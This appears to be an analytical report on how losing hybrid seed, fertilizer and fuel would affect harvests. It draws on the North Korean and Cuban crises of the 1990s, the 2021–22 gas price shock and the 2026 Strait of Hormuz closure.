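Most maize farmers in rich countries, and many elsewhere, sow hybrids. A breeder makes a hybrid by crossing two inbred lines, which are plants so closely bred that both copies of nearly every gene are the same. Inbred plants are small and weak, but their hybrid offspring get a different copy of a gene from each parent wherever the lines differ, and are much more vigorous.

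That vigour drops in the next generation. When hybrid plants pollinate one another, about half of their offspring get two matching copies of any given gene at which the inbred lines differed. The geneticist Sewall Wright gave a simple rule for the result:

yield from saved seed = H − (H − P) ÷ n

H is the yield of the hybrid, P is the average yield of its inbred parents, and n is the number of inbred lines it was bred from. Suppose a hybrid from two lines yields 12 tonnes per hectare and the lines yield 5. Its saved seed then yields 12 − 7 ÷ 2, or 8.5 tonnes, a loss of 29%. With the same yields, saved seed from a three-line hybrid, a common kind in Africa, would lose 19%. A reasonable range for real losses is 15–35%.

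If the farmer saves seed again the following year, yields should fall little further. Wind mixes the pollen across a large field, so the share of matching gene copies stays about the same, though it rises if the farmer saves seed from only a few ears. Maize makes up about 40% of the world's cereals by weight. If 85% of it came from hybrids and that part of the harvest fell by 29%, world cereal production would fall by about 10%.

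Wheat, barley, soybeans and most rice pollinate themselves and breed true, so a farmer can sow part of the last harvest. But about half of China's rice is hybrid, as are nearly all sugar beet and sunflowers and much of the world's canola and vegetable seed. Potatoes grown from pieces of tuber are genetically identical to their parent, but the tubers pass on viruses, so yields decline over several generations unless farmers get clean stock. Saved wheat can carry smuts and bunts, fungal diseases that farmers normally control by treating the seed with fungicide.

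Saving seed also uses up some of the food. Maize needs very little seed, since 160 ears with about 500 kernels each are enough to sow a hectare in Nebraska. Wheat needs around 150 kg per hectare, or 4% of a 3.5-tonne crop. If the yield dropped to 1.5 tonnes, the seed would take 10% of the crop, and people might be hungry enough to eat the seed.

### Who produces seed, and how much is in store

Four companies, Bayer, Corteva, Syngenta and BASF, sell roughly half of the world's commercial seed by value. Bayer and Corteva supply about 70% of American maize seed. Many farmers in Africa and South Asia hardly depend on these firms, because they save their own seed or get it from neighbours and local markets.

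Seed production is less concentrated than sales, since the companies hire thousands of farmers to grow the seed. China is a partial exception because most of its hybrid maize seed comes from Gansu and Xinjiang, two dry northwestern regions where the crop needs irrigation. A water or power failure there could affect maize across the country.

Seed for each spring's maize grows during the previous summer, and by winter seed companies have nearly all of it in store. If trucks can deliver it, farmers can sow one more normal crop after production stops. Companies also carry over some seed as insurance against a bad year. They don't publish detailed figures, but this reserve is probably much less than a full year's supply. Maize seed keeps for several years in a cool, dry store, and less time if the cooling fails. Gene banks can't fill the gap because they hold only small samples for breeders.

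A government could keep producing hybrid maize seed on little land. If a seed field yields 2.5 tonnes of kernels weighing 0.3 grams each, one hectare produces enough seed to sow about 100 hectares. But the growers would need the two inbred parent lines, which belong to the seed companies, and workers to pull the tassels off one line so that the other pollinates it.

### Which loss would come first?

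The table gives a rough order, for a halt that begins with normal stocks of seed and few pesticides in store.

| Input | When the loss appears | What happens afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fungicides and insecticides | Within weeks if there is an outbreak | Varies from year to year with the weather |
| Herbicides | In the next crop sown | Grows as weeds shed more seed |
| Hybrid maize seed | In the second harvest | Levels off |
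| Potash | After a few years on sand, or decades on clay | Slow decline |
| Phosphate | Almost at once on poor soils, after 10 years or more on rich ones | Slow decline |

Losing nitrogen fertilizer at the same time would change some of these effects. A smaller crop removes less phosphorus, so the soil's reserves would last longer. Thin, nitrogen-starved crops also suffer less from some fungal diseases. Oerke and Dehne estimate lower disease losses in barley than in wheat, and attribute the difference partly to barley often getting less fertilizer. Weeds would probably do more harm, because they would compete with the crop for the little nitrogen the soil still supplied.

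## What happened when North Korea and Cuba lost fuel and fertilizer?

As Soviet aid ended around 1990, North Korea and Cuba each lost roughly three-quarters of their fertilizer and more than half of their imported oil within a few years. Hundreds of thousands of North Koreans died in the famine that followed. Cubans lost weight and some fell ill, but Cuba had no mass famine. The two countries offer some of the best evidence of what happens when a mechanized farming system loses several inputs at once.

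### North Korean farming in the 1980s

North Korea is cold and mountainous, and only 17% of its land is suitable for crops. The government still wanted the country to feed itself, and tried to make up for the poor conditions with industrial inputs. In the 1980s its farms used more than three times as much fertilizer per hectare as American farms and nearly as much as Japanese ones, according to *Turning Back the Clock* (Noland, 2024). Tractors did 70% of the ploughing by 1977, according to the lecture slides *The North Korean Famine* (Sorensen, 2018).

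*Fuel and Famine* (Williams, Von Hippel and Hayes, 2000), written for the Nautilus Institute, a research group, gives the fullest account of how these farms used energy. Farmers irrigated about a million hectares, mostly with surface water that more than 30,000 pumping stations lifted into reservoirs or onto the fields. Most of the pumps were electric and little of the water flowed by gravity, so a power cut stopped most of the irrigation.

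The pumps needed only about 1.2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, less than 3% of the electricity the country generated in 1990. But they did more than half of their pumping in May, when farmers flood the rice paddies. They then drew at least 900 megawatts, which by 1996 was over a third of what the failing grid could deliver. The estimate in Sorensen's slides that irrigation used up to a third of the country's electricity can only be true of such a peak.

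North Korea made 80–90% of its own fertilizer. Full production took 1.5–2 million tonnes of coal a year, as both fuel and raw material, and 5 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, four times what the irrigation pumps used. *Famine in North Korea* (Haggard and Noland, 2007) describes the factories as dependent on imported petrochemicals rather than coal. The plants may have used different raw materials, but all needed power and transport.

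### How one shortage caused the next

The Soviet Union had sold North Korea oil far below the market price. In 1990 it demanded world prices in hard currency, which North Korea didn't have, and within a year Soviet oil shipments fell by more than 75%. China became the main supplier, but by 1996 North Korea's total oil imports were about 40% of their 1990 level.

Losing oil also led to shortages of coal and electricity, although North Korea had its own coal and hydropower. Mining machines ran short of fuel, and Soviet spare parts for mines and power stations stopped arriving. Without enough coal, factories could not make spare parts for trains or steel to repair the tracks, so the railways delivered even less coal. Floods in 1995 and 1996 then filled some mines with water and damaged hydropower turbines. Between 1990 and 1996, coal output fell by about half, electricity generation fell from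 46 to 24 billion kilowatt-hours, and rail freight fell by 60%.

North Korea's fertilizer factories needed up to a tenth of the available coal and depended on the railways to deliver it. An important nitrogen plant at Hamhung had stopped working by 1994. Before the crisis, the country made 600,000–800,000 tonnes of fertilizer nutrients a year (nitrogen, phosphate and potash together). From 1995, it made less than 100,000 tonnes a year. Even with imports and aid, farmers had only 160,000 tonnes in 1999.

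The pumps still ran, but unreliably. Records from three large pumping stations show an average of nearly 600 power failures and 2,300 hours without power a year, or about a quarter of the time. Low voltage also damages electric motors. In 1998, a UN mission estimated that crops were getting about a quarter less water than they needed.

Diesel supplies fell further on North Korean farms than elsewhere because the army kept most of its share. The national supply dropped from 750,000 tonnes in 1990 to about 300,000. The army took an estimated 160,000 tonnes, which left 140,000 for transport, industry and farming, and farming alone needed that much. Farms got 25,000–35,000 tonnes, down from at least 120,000. Because there were few trucks and trains, farms used some of this diesel to haul goods with tractors, which left even less for ploughing. About 80% of farm machinery was out of use.

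The shortage of household coal also affected the fields, because families burned more wood and crop waste, some of which would otherwise have fed animals or gone into compost.

### People replaced the tractors

In 1998 the UN mission found that farmers grew the whole maize crop with hand labour and draft animals, and used machines on rice only for the first tillage. Williams and colleagues estimate that field work took 743 million hours a year, compared with 450 million with normal inputs. That is about 48 extra hours a year for each of the 6 million people living on farms.

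The area under grain was about 1.43 million hectares in the crisis, slightly more than the 1.37 million hectares that the same estimates give for normal conditions. North Korea had about four farm residents for every hectare of grain, whereas Nebraska has about one resident, including those in towns and cities, for every two hectares of maize. With that many people on farms, North Korea could keep its fields planted after losing diesel, which Nebraska might not be able to do. The loss of diesel still delayed transplanting and harvesting, which is damaging where the growing season is short, and hungry people had to do harder work.

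Yields fell by nearly half, from 6.0 to 3.1 tonnes per hectare for rice and from 5.0 to 2.6 for maize. Williams and colleagues consider the lack of fertilizer the largest single cause, and a rough calculation supports them. Their figures for one county imply that nitrogen on rice fell from about 160 to 30 kg per hectare. The general response curve of van Grinsven and colleagues implies that, with a soil supply of 50 kg, this would reduce yields by 43% once the nitrogen left over from earlier fertilizer had gone, as most of it would have by 1998. Flooded rice usually responds less to nitrogen than this curve suggests, so poor irrigation and late field work probably account for some of the loss. The yields are themselves estimates that draw on UN reports, which weakens the support this calculation provides.

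### How far did the harvest fall?

Williams and colleagues report that grain production fell from 8 million tonnes in 1990 to 2.5 million in 1996, a drop of 69%. Other series show a drop about half as large. The table combines grain estimates collected by Haggard and Noland with official harvests and net imports from Lee's *The DPRK Famine of 1994-2000* (2005). Grain is in million tonnes. Fertilizer and farm diesel are in thousand tonnes and come from Williams and colleagues, who do not give figures for every year.

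| Year | Official harvest | US estimate | South Korean estimate | Net grain imports, including aid | Fertilizer nutrients | Farm diesel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1990 | 9.0 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 0.6 | 600–800 made | 120 or more |
| 1991 | 8.9 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 1.6 | | |
| 1992 | 8.8 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 1.2 | | |
| 1993 | 9.0 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 1.5 | | |
| 1994 | 7.1 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 0.6 | | |
| 1995 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 1.0 | under 100 made | |
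| 1996 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 1.1 | under 100 made | 25–35 |
| 1997 | 2.7 | | | 1.5 | under 100 made | |
| 1998 | 3.2 | | | 1.5 | under 100 made | |
| 1999 | 4.3 | | | 1.2 | 160 used | |

The official series shows a steady harvest and then a collapse, and FAO's figures closely match it. The American and South Korean series show a slow decline that began by 1991 and totaled 33–37% by 1996.

Haggard and Noland find the slow decline much more plausible. A harvest of 9 million tonnes would have been about 400 kg of grain per person, yet in 1991 the government was already urging people to eat only two meals a day. The government also had reasons to misreport harvests. It did not want to look weak during a confrontation over its nuclear programme in the early 1990s, and once it was asking for aid, reporting a larger loss would bring in more food. Local officials had targets to meet, and a North Korean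 agricultural expert who defected in 1995 described them borrowing grain from one another to show inspectors that they had met them.

Some of the difference may come from weighing rice in the husk in the early years and without it later. But if half of the 9 million tonnes was rice in the husk, milling would reduce the total only to about 7.4 million, still well above the outside estimates of 5.1–5.5 million.

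Haggard and Noland acknowledge that the outside estimates may be too high for 1996 and 1997. The official ones may be too low, because they would miss grain that farmers hid. After the 1995 harvest the government cut the grain that farmers could keep from 167 to 107 kg per person. The next year about half of the 2.3-million-tonne maize crop disappeared. UN assessors thought hungry people had eaten it early, but that much grain would have fed the whole country for more than three months at a minimal ration. Haggard and Noland suspect that farmers hoarded a lot of it. A fall of a third to a half from 1990 to 1996 therefore seems more likely than 69%.

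### Floods, fuel or policy?

Even in the official figures, North Korea's harvest fell by 21% in 1994, the year before the severe floods of 1995. This is a problem for any explanation of the famine that starts with the floods. American and South Korean estimates show a slightly better harvest in 1995 than in 1994. The North Korean government blamed natural disasters. The Association for Asian Studies calls the floods the immediate cause of the famine but traces the deeper causes to decades of bad policy. Farmers had also made flooding worse by clearing steep hillsides for crops, which let soil wash into the rivers.

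Haggard and Noland cite two economic analyses in which the weather also played a minor role. Heather Smith and Yiping Huang concluded from a statistical analysis of farm output that the sudden loss of inputs set off the crisis and that climate was at most a secondary cause. In a model of the whole economy, restoring all the flooded land and damaged equipment made little difference to the food supply.

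Farming already had problems before the Soviet Union cut its aid. Sorensen dates the peak grain harvest to 1984. Continuous cropping and heavy fertilizer use had made the soil more acidic, and little good farmland was left unused. These problems could explain a slow decline in the late 1980s, but they are unlikely to explain why yields fell by half.

Williams and colleagues disagree with Haggard and Noland partly about what needs explaining. Shortages of energy and fertilizer explain the smaller harvests. Haggard and Noland mainly ask why smaller harvests led to mass death, since a country can import food when its own crops fail. They calculate that North Korea's total food supply stayed above minimum human needs throughout the 1990s, even using the low official harvest figures.

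That margin was thin, since 22 million people need about 3.7 million tonnes of grain a year at 167 kg each, and the official 1996 harvest and the next year's imports totaled 4.0 million. The remaining 0.3 million tonnes would have had to cover seed, animal feed and spoilage, for which UN agencies at one point allowed 2.3 million. Everyone would also have needed an equal share, which would have been hard to deliver because the trains had largely stopped. Haggard and Noland are more convincing when they argue that a modest increase in imports would have made a large difference.

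Instead, imports fell when the country most needed them. China, which had supplied most of North Korea's imported grain, had a poor maize crop in 1993 and began asking for cash. Its maize exports to North Korea dropped by 80% in 1994, according to Lee. Haggard and Noland consider this the most likely external trigger of the famine. North Korea could not borrow to buy grain elsewhere because it had defaulted on its foreign debts in the 1970s. Its exports also fell by 50–60% between 1990 and 1995, while Vietnam, which suffered a similar loss of Soviet trade, nearly tripled its exports by reforming its economy.

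The government was also slow to ask for help. It invited the World Food Programme to visit in 1991, but showed the team no sign of a shortage. It did not appeal openly until 1995, and aid did not arrive in volume until 1996. As aid increased, the government bought less food commercially and spent some of the foreign currency it saved on military imports. Lee judges the government less harshly, pointing out that it had been increasing grain imports since the late 1980s and opened the country to foreign aid workers once the situation became desperate. Foreign governments also missed warnings. In 1994 North Korean negotiators asked the United States for 2.5 million tonnes of food, and the Americans apparently did not realize how large a shortage that implied.

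Policy also affected the energy shortage. At 1999 prices, importing the missing farm diesel would have cost $21–32 million a year and the missing fertilizer $150–240 million. The government could also have covered the farms' diesel shortfall by taking half to three-quarters of the army's diesel. So the loss of Soviet oil made a serious decline in farming very likely, but the government had several ways to prevent a famine. Most of these depended on other countries having food, fuel or fertilizer to sell, which they might not have in a worldwide halt.

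### Who died, and how many?

The famine hit cities hardest, especially industrial ones in the northeast. Farmers could keep back some grain, but about 70% of the population relied on state rations. In the two northeastern Hamgyong provinces, the 1993 rice and maize harvest was 41% below its 1989–92 average, even though the officially reported national harvest was good. The government stopped sending grain there in 1994. By the end of 1997, the official ration for non-farmers there was about 217–243 grams a day, and refugees reported getting only 30 grams. An office worker's standard ration in the 1950s had been 700 grams.

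Estimates of the death toll differ more than tenfold. North Korea's government admitted to about 220,000 deaths. Andrew Natsios, an American aid official who wrote a book about the famine, put the number at 2.5–3.5 million, according to the Wilson Center. The estimates in the millions come largely from interviews with refugees in China. Some 80–90% of those interviewed in the main surveys came from the Hamgyong provinces, which had the country's highest death rate even before the famine, so extrapolating from these interviews to the whole country exaggerates the total.

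Haggard and Noland estimate that North Korea's famine killed 600,000 to 1 million people, or 3–5% of the population. They rely partly on Goodkind and West (2001), who lacked good death records and so used the pattern of mortality from China's famine of 1958–61, adjusted using a survey of malnourished North Korean children. Lee thinks the comparison with China is misleading, because China's famine was shorter and mainly rural, but reaches a similar estimate of 580,000 to 1.1 million. Lee compares the population in 2000 with the number expected without a famine, so part of the gap may be children who were never born rather than people who died.

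A 2008 census gave demographers a better check, and most estimates since then are lower. *Demographic Changes in North Korea* (Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek, 2012) puts famine deaths at 240,000–420,000 and attributes 600,000–850,000 deaths to the whole period of worsening living conditions from 1993 to 2008. *A Study on the Population Structure of Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (Jeon, Kim and Park, 2015) objects that the lower range assumes life expectancy was back to its 1993 level by 2000, and would then have fallen again without any obvious cause. It estimates 490,000–574,000 deaths. An article on VoxEU gives 336,000 for 1995–2000.

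The most likely number is therefore between 250,000 and 600,000. But both censuses came from the North Korean government, so a higher number is possible.

### Why Cuba went hungry but did not starve

Cuba's losses of farm inputs were similar to North Korea's. *The Greening of the Revolution* (Peter Rosset and Medea Benjamin, 1994) reports that between 1989 and 1992 oil imports fell from about 13 to 6 million tonnes and fertilizer imports from 1.3 to 0.3 million. Pesticide imports fell by more than 60%. The government called the following years the "Special Period in Time of Peace". Production of sugar, the main crop, fell from about 8 million tonnes in 1990 to just over 4 million in 1993.

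Food intake in Cuba fell by about a third, from 2,899 kilocalories per person a day in 1988 to 1,863 in 1993, according to a 2007 study by Manuel Franco and colleagues in the *American Journal of Epidemiology*. The average adult lost several kilograms. More than 50,000 people developed a nerve disease that damaged their eyesight or limbs, and doctors linked the disease to poor diet. Deaths among old people rose, but infant mortality continued to fall.

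Cubans could lose more food before they starved, because they had been eating well above the 2,200 kilocalories or so that people need on average, while North Korea had cut rations repeatedly since 1973. Cuba also gave nearly everyone the same basic ration, with extra milk for small children, whereas North Korea based rations on a person's job and gave the capital more than the provinces.

Cuba had also exported most of its sugar and imported over half of its food, so much of the damage from missing fertilizer fell on a crop that Cubans mostly didn't eat. The smaller sugar crop still hurt them because it paid for less imported food. Cuba is therefore a poor guide to how much food a country loses when it loses fertilizer. Its warm climate also let people plant cassava, sweet potatoes and plantains for much of the year, and they didn't need coal to survive the winter.

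The Cuban government broke up most of the large state farms into cooperatives in 1993 and allowed farmers to sell surplus food at market prices in 1994. Farmers trained more than 100,000 additional oxen to replace tractors. City gardens became the best-known part of the recovery, but they mainly supplied vegetables. Cuba still relied heavily on imports for staple foods, and paid for them partly with money from tourists and from relatives abroad. It grows almost no wheat, so it imported the flour for its bread even during the worst years.

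## How concentrated is ammonia production, and what have supply shocks done to harvests?

Cuba and North Korea both depended on the Soviet Union, so one supplier's decision was enough to cut off most of their inputs. No single country could cut off most of the world's nitrogen. According to the IEA's roadmap, China made about 30% of the world's ammonia in 2020, while Russia, the Middle East, the United States, the European Union and India made 8–10% each. Halving world production would mean stopping production in China and two or three of the others. Trade is much more concentrated, which is why a war in one region could double the price of urea in 2026.

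### Who makes ammonia, and who sells it

China's share is probably somewhat higher now. CRU (2026), a consultancy that follows fertilizer markets, expected the country to make a record 72 million tonnes of urea in 2025. That takes about 41 million tonnes of ammonia, more than a fifth of world production in 2020.

About 85% of China's ammonia is made from coal, most of it mined at home, so a gas shortage abroad has little effect on Chinese output. But the coal route needs about twelve times as much electricity per tonne as the gas route, so it is more vulnerable to a power failure.

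Most countries keep most of the nitrogen they produce. Only about a tenth of the world's ammonia is traded as ammonia, because it is a toxic gas that ships have to carry cold or under pressure. Urea is easier to ship, and countries trade about 50 million tonnes of it a year, a little over a quarter of output. Food Security Portal's *How fertilizer policies could exacerbate Hormuz price shocks*, an analysis by economists at North Dakota State University and the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), puts the Persian Gulf's share of urea exports at roughly 40%.

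Other figures for the Gulf vary from 16% to 45%, mostly because they are shares of different things. The table combines figures from the Food Security Portal, IFPRI's *Iran war*, Pro Farmer's *Fertilizer prices have further to rise, even in a best-case scenario*, MarineLink's *Fertilizer Shipments Should Bounce Back with U.S.-Iran Deal* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Kpler Analyst Puts September Middle East Fertilizer Export Drop at 70%-75%* (2026).

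| Share of what | Share held by the Gulf or the Middle East |
| --- | --- |
| World ammonia production | 8–10% |
| All fertilizer shipments by sea | 16% |
| Exports of diammonium phosphate (DAP), a common phosphate fertilizer | 23% |
| Exports of nitrogen fertilizer | 25% |
| Traded ammonia | over 25% |
| Exports of urea | 33–43% |
| Exports of sulphur | 40–45% |

People sometimes confuse shares of fertilizer trade with shares of fertilizer use. The head of the UN's fertilizer task force said that a third of the world's fertilizers used to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, according to Gulf News' *UN urges US, Iran to allow fertiliser shipments through Strait of Hormuz* (2026). That figure is roughly right for internationally traded urea but several times too high for the fertilizer that farmers use.

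China, Russia, Egypt and Indonesia supplied about 35% of the world's nitrogen and phosphate exports in 2020–21. They supplied 47% of the exports from outside the Gulf, which implies that the Gulf's share of the world total was about 25%. Together, the four countries and the Gulf therefore supplied some 60% of exports.

All four limit what their producers may sell abroad. China exported 5–6 million tonnes of urea in 2021, 0.26 million in 2024 and 5.8 million in 2025. Even the largest of those amounts is only about 8% of China's production, but the increase from 2024 to 2025 was about a tenth of world trade, so export limits that affect a small share of China's output can leave importers badly short.

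Some countries import gas to make their own nitrogen fertilizer. India makes most of its urea at home, largely from gas that arrives by ship, but still imports 8–10 million tonnes of urea a year, almost 20% of world imports. A blocked sea route can therefore reduce both its urea imports and its supply of gas for making urea at the same time.

### The gas price shock of 2021–22

European gas prices began to climb in 2021, as Russia sent less gas and buyers competed for shipments of liquefied gas. They rose much further after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. A typical European ammonia plant uses about 36 gigajoules of gas per tonne. Traders price gas in millions of British thermal units (MMBtu), and 36 gigajoules is about 34 of them:

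gas cost of a tonne of ammonia = 34 × price of gas per MMBtu

Making a tonne of urea takes 0.57 tonnes of ammonia, so the gas costs a little over half as much as for a tonne of ammonia. The table uses average benchmark prices for each period.

| Period | European gas, $ per MMBtu | Gas for a tonne of ammonia | Gas for a tonne of urea | World price of urea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 3.2 | $110 | $60 | $230 |
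| 2021 | 16 | $550 | $310 | $480 |
| 2022 | 40 | $1,370 | $780 | $700 |
| August 2022 | 70 | $2,380 | $1,360 | about $600 |

By August 2022, the gas needed to make a tonne of urea in Europe cost more than twice the urea's selling price. American producers paid about $6.50 per million BTU for gas that year, or roughly $125 per tonne of urea, and made very large profits.

European producers therefore curtailed more than 70% of the region's capacity, according to a statement that month from Fertilizers Europe, their trade association. The European Union makes only 8–10% of the world's ammonia, so this was about 6% of the world total. Some producers restarted plants within weeks as gas got cheaper, and others imported ammonia to keep making nitrate fertilizer. New plants had also opened in India and Nigeria.

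Urea peaked at about $925 a tonne and diammonium phosphate at more than $1,000, according to Noria Research. Export limits tightened supply further, as China began holding back shipments in late 2021 and Russia introduced quotas that December. By mid-2023, urea was back near $300.

Farmers cut fertilizer use much less than these prices might suggest. World nitrogen use fell about 4%, from roughly 113 million tonnes in 2020 to 109 million in 2021 and 108 million in 2022, according to UN statistics. Phosphate and potash use fell by more, which makes sense because most soils hold a reserve of both. The average cereal yield stayed a little above 4 tonnes per hectare, and total production was almost unchanged in 2022 before reaching a record in 2023.

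Grain prices explain part of this. Urea cost four times as much in April 2022 as in 2020, but the price of maize had also doubled, so a kilogram of nitrogen went from costing as much as 3 kg of maize to costing as much as 5.8 kg. If yields follow van Grinsven and colleagues' response curve, with a maximum of 9 tonnes per hectare, a farmer who stops adding nitrogen when the last kilogram no longer pays for itself would use about 8 kg less per hectare. This would reduce the yield by 0.4%, because the curve is nearly flat at that point.

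Governments also paid much of the cost of fertilizer. India spent roughly $32 billion on fertilizer subsidies in 2022–23, so its farmers paid almost none of the increase in urea prices.

The supply shock could have reduced yields somewhat even though the world average stayed stable. Yields normally rise by around 1% a year, so a loss of half a percent would be hard to see, and war and drought were changing harvests in Ukraine and western Europe at the same time. Farmers in poor countries without large subsidies, particularly in sub-Saharan Africa, already used less fertilizer and cut their use more deeply. They lost more grain for each kilogram of nitrogen they didn't apply, but they grow too little of the world's cereals to affect the average much.

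### The Strait of Hormuz closes

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which responded by blocking most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Unlike the producers who lost access to affordable gas in 2022, the Gulf's producers had plenty of gas, but their ships could not leave.

The closure blocked about 21 million tonnes a year of urea export capacity and about 4 million tonnes of DAP, according to Food Security Portal. Urea is 46% nitrogen, so

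21 × 0.46 = 9.7 million tonnes of nitrogen

The world now uses around 115 million tonnes of fertilizer nitrogen a year, so the blocked amount is about 8% of the total. If every farmer used 8% less, the general response curve gives a long-term yield loss of 0.7% on a field that normally gets 180 kg per hectare and 3% on one that gets 60 kg. With no synthetic nitrogen at all, the losses would be 62% and 47% respectively. A total halt would therefore remove about twelve times as much nitrogen as a year-long closure but reduce yields by 15 to 90 times as much.

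The 8% is only a rough measure of the shock. It leaves out the Gulf's ammonia exports and the fertilizer that South Asian plants could not make because their gas came through the same strait. But it also describes capacity over a full year, and actual losses were smaller. IFPRI estimated in June that the closure had suspended 3.9 million tonnes of urea exports, or 1.8 million tonnes of nitrogen. At the full rate, the loss over three and a half months would have been about 6 million tonnes of urea.

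The United States and Iran signed an interim agreement on 17 June, and fertilizer shipments were picking up by late June, according to Maritime Logistics Professional's *Fertilizer Exports Ramp Up Through Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The truce collapsed on 8 July. Ship-tracking data showed almost no fertilizer leaving for much of July and August, although trackers miss ships that switch off their transmitters. In September the Middle East exported 994,000 tonnes of fertilizer, down from 3.41 million a year earlier, according to an analyst at the data firm Kpler, cited by EconoTimes. In mid-November the UN was still asking both governments to let five fertilizer ships a day through.

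Estimates of how far world fertilizer trade fell differ. Deccan Chronicle's *Global Fertiliser Trade Drops 30% Amid Mideast War* (2026) reports a 30% drop, citing the UN. But the same day, MarineLink published figures from the shipping association BIMCO showing that shipments had fallen 11% since the war began, with urea down 12%, phosphates 28% and sulphur 30%. IFPRI later reported that nitrogen exports fell 9% in the first half of the year. The lower figures are more convincing, because two separate counts nearly agree and a 30% drop would mean that other exporters had replaced almost none of the lost supply.

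### Prices, export bans and subsidies

Urea roughly doubled in price by the end of April, while DAP rose by about 35%. IFPRI-AMIS (2026), a set of slides from a seminar on 23 April, shows smaller rises since the start of the war: 53% for nitrogen, 22% for phosphate and 6% for potash. The slides use prices in the United States, Brazil and India, where the increase may have arrived later. Potash prices hardly moved because most potash comes from Canada, Russia and Belarus.

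The economists behind the Food Security Portal analysis used a model of the fertilizer market to work out how much governments outside the Gulf could add to the shock or take away from it. In their baseline, the strait stays contested for much of 2026, trade through it returns to about half of normal by August and three-quarters by early 2027, and the export limits of 2024 remain. They then changed one policy at a time:

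| Policy change | Change in urea exports, million tonnes | Effect on the price of urea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China, Egypt and Indonesia relax their limits | +6.1 | below pre-war level by early 2027 |
| Egypt, Indonesia and Russia tighten slightly | −1.0 | +$29 a tonne |
| The same three tighten much more | −3.5 | +$134 a tonne |
| India caps its subsidies | | −1% to −2% |
| South America and Southeast Asia add subsidies | | up to +5% |

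The $134 is striking because 3.5 million tonnes, though 7% of trade, is less than 2% of the urea the world makes. Prices react so strongly because producers can't quickly make more urea. Existing plants already run at 85–95% of capacity when prices are high, and a new ammonia plant takes three to five years to build. Many buyers also don't cut back when prices rise. India fixes the price its farmers pay for urea, so they keep buying, and farmers in countries without such subsidies, such as Brazil, have to make most of the cuts.

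Subsidies matter less in the model partly because India's subsidies are already so large. The analysis covers only prices and trade and, by design, does not estimate the effect on yields.

Governments both restricted and loosened exports. Russia raised its fertilizer export quota from about 18.7 million tonnes for December to May to 20 million for June to November. China banned urea exports, then lifted the ban at the end of May, after which prices softened. India suspended sulphur exports in July, though Argus Media's *India’s sulphur export halt to trim availability* (2026) forecast little effect because shipments had already slowed.

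### Why nitrogen got cheaper while the strait stayed shut

In the spring, forecasters expected nitrogen to remain expensive. Pro Farmer reported one set of projections that put American urea in the autumn 35% above its pre-crisis price even if the strait reopened quickly, and 56% above if ships still faced attack. The strait reopened only briefly, yet on 18 September IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping* (2026) reported that nitrogen markets were returning to pre-war levels.

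Extra exports from elsewhere are a large part of the reason. In the first half of 2026, China's nitrogen exports rose by about 47% to 2.8 million tonnes of nitrogen, and American exports rose by nearly 60% to 1.2 million. These two increases alone came to about 1.3 million tonnes, or about 40% of the 3.2 million that the Gulf's blocked urea capacity would have supplied from March to June.

Demand also fell. Farmers in the northern hemisphere buy most of their nitrogen for spring, and AgWeb's *Strait Of Hormuz Is Open* quotes an industry representative who attributes much of the fall in prices to the end of that season. Some farmers probably also bought less because they couldn't afford it. FAO (2026) compared fertilizer costs with crop prices for Brazilian maize, European wheat, Southeast Asian rice and American soybeans, and found that fertilizer was least affordable between April and June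 for all four. High grain prices had partly offset fertilizer costs in 2022, but grain stayed cheap in 2026.

A normal price in September therefore means that supply matched what farmers were still willing and able to buy, which may have been less nitrogen than crops normally get. FAO expects world nitrogen fertilizer output to fall in 2026.

Phosphate did not recover in the same way because sulphur is limiting production. Manufacturers dissolve phosphate rock in sulphuric acid, which they make from sulphur. Most sulphur is a by-product of oil and gas refining, so producers can't easily make more when the price rises. The price more than doubled in the six months to September. Morocco and China have the rock and the factories but import sulphur, so a blockade thousands of kilometres away raised their costs and held back their output.

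The return to normal may also have been partial or brief. In November the head of the UN task force said fertilizer prices were still 30% higher than before the blockades, but didn't specify which fertilizers. IFPRI had warned in September that seasonal buying could raise nitrogen prices again.

### The harvest of 2026 and the outlook for 2027

On 4 December, FAO forecast world cereal production of 3,000 million tonnes for 2026, which is 1.7% less than in 2025 but still the second-highest total on record. The forecast had been 2,982 million tonnes in late May, according to MercoPress' *FAO expects world cereal output and trade projected to decline* (2026), and it rose while the strait remained largely closed.

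It is unclear how much of the 1.7% drop is due to fertilizer, but the effect can't be much more than a small part of the harvest. The comparison is with a record year, and wheat accounts for the largest fall. Rice is the more worrying crop. FAO forecasts that rice production will fall 2.5% to 552 million tonnes, the first decline in four seasons (summarized in Yıldırım, 2026, *FAO'ya göre, küresel gıda arzı yeterli olsa da riskler artıyor*). FAO blames farmers' low profit margins and El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that brings drought to parts of Asia. Expensive fertilizer is one reason margins are low.

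Cereal stocks should still grow by 17 million tonnes, or 1.8%, by the end of the 2026/27 seasons, but much of the increase is wheat in Russia and Ukraine that exporters can't ship because of the war there.

The 2026 harvest is also a weak test of how the closure affects crop production. Farmers in the northern hemisphere had sown their winter wheat months before the war. IFPRI found that most American farmers had enough fertilizer for spring planting and that India had enough for its monsoon crop. It expected greater risk to later crops, including India's winter crop. Kpler's analyst likewise expected the year's fertilizer deficits to reduce harvests in 2027.

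FAO reports that high fertilizer and fuel costs are discouraging major wheat growers outside South Asia from expanding their planted area for 2027, though sowing conditions are broadly good. South African farmers may plant about 10% less maize. Argentina's prospects are strong, and demand for feed and ethanol is supporting planting in Brazil. The weather could matter more than any of these factors. American forecasters see an 83% chance of a historically strong El Niño at the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Fertilizer Disruptions Raise 2027 Food Supply Risks* (2026). If the 2027 harvest is poor, it will be hard to tell how much of the shortfall was due to a lack of fertilizer rather than the weather.

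IFPRI judged in June that fertilizer markets would not return to normal before the end of 2026 even if the war ended immediately, and that a long conflict could extend the crisis into 2028. A fertilizer plant usually takes five to eight weeks to restart after a shutdown, and several years if it needs structural repairs.

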